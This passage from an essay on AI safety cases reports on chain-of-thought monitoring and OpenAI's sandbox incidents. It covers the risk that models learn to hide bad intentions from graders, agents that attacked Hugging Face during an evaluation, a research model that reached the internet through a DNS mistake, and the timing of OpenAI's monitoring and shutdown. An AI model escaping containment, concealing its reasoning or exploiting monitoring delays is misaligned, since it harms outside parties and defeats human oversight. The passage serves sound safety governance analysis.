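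Training can make the chain of thought less useful. If an automated grader reads the reasoning and penalises bad intentions, the model may learn to stop writing them down while still acting on them. The guidelines therefore say that graders shouldn't see the reasoning. Feakins and colleagues mention another threat, that designs with hidden reasoning may perform better than those with readable reasoning. Either problem would weaken monitoring and externalised reasoning, two of the methods that Clymer and colleagues rated most highly.

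### Agents that left their test environments

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI later said the incident showed why it should not rely only on sandboxes, the restricted environments in which it trains and tests models. It now has teams of its strongest models attack these environments by trying to reach the internet, get past security boundaries or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from.

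This is the best evidence for York's objection to safety cases written only for release. The harm happened during testing, so a safety case completed just before release would have come too late to prevent it. OpenAI could not assume that the test environment kept the outside world safe, so it would have needed an argument for the evaluation itself, showing that the isolation worked.

The incident also complicates the idea that models behave better when tested, since these agents attacked a real company during a test. A developer can't assume that its test results understate or overstate the danger. It needs evidence about why the model acted as it did and whether the same reason would apply in deployment.

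OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the new monitoring, in which classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a piece of text about the size of a short word) and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. Staff were then expected to pause the activity unless they established within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false, so an agent could continue for about an hour. The monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered.

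ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's later account, says that on 20 September another model, a research model in training, gained limited internet access by using a mistake in the settings of the domain name system, which translates web addresses. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a "control room" that can stop a model's further output within 35 seconds of an order. If the August targets still apply, OpenAI now takes much longer to notice a problem than to stop it.

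The second escape came after OpenAI had strengthened its isolation and monitoring. It shows how quickly a claim such as "the model cannot reach the internet" can become false, and why a safety case needs a rule for what to do when that happens. The company did discover the escape, so the incident doesn't show that the new measures were useless.

### What developers have committed to

Eight days later, on 28 September, OpenAI published guidelines titled *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. OpenAI said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documents would amount to safety cases, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". It doubted that safety cases for frontier training could yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings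 behaviour that is hard to predict.

Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the proposed procedure:

- The documentation covers alignment training, containment and monitoring.
- A colleague writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws and gives a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond.
- Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the documents, and any one of them can veto the run.
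- Auditors get enough access to check the claims.
- If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the argument, such as a new security flaw, the company starts a plan to pause all the affected runs.
- After a serious incident, the company publishes its findings.

The dissenting report is close to the risk case that Clymer and colleagues proposed and York dismissed. It also directly addresses the worry about confirmation bias, but only partly, because the dissenter and the leaders with a veto all work for the company that wants the model. The rule about invalidated arguments comes closer to York's idea of a safety case that people maintain over time.

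The guidelines apply to reinforcement learning but not to deployment inside or outside the company. They also begin with three kinds of safeguard, whereas York would begin by analysing what could go wrong. A team could describe its containment in detail and still overlook a hazard that none of the three safeguards addresses.

In November, OpenAI said it had introduced a safety case process and now required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before release. It also said that frontier training should run without live internet access. These reviews cover much more of a model's life than the September guidelines did. The company had also held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which is some evidence against Greenblatt's view that developers wouldn't stop. But the pauses in training followed actual incidents. A better test of his view would be whether a company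 stopped because it couldn't complete a safety case, before anything had gone wrong.

OpenAI's formal compliance policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, is narrower. OpenAI wrote it to meet a California law and the EU's AI Act. It applies to models OpenAI has released, and to internal use only in some cases where a model might get around human oversight.

Other developers made commitments earlier. In 2024, AISI noted that Google DeepMind's policy included a safety case checked by a red team as one of its levels of protection, and that Anthropic planned "affirmative cases" for more capable models. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* quotes a later version of Anthropic's commitment, which was to identify the most immediate risks from models with misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them to acceptable levels. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, so the 2025 wording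 may no longer apply.

The latest proposal would extend such requirements to competing companies. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary from 1 December, OpenAI wants developers to agree on capability thresholds and to show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each one. The first check would assess how well people can monitor the model. OpenAI has not specified where the first threshold should be or what a developer would have to show to pass it.
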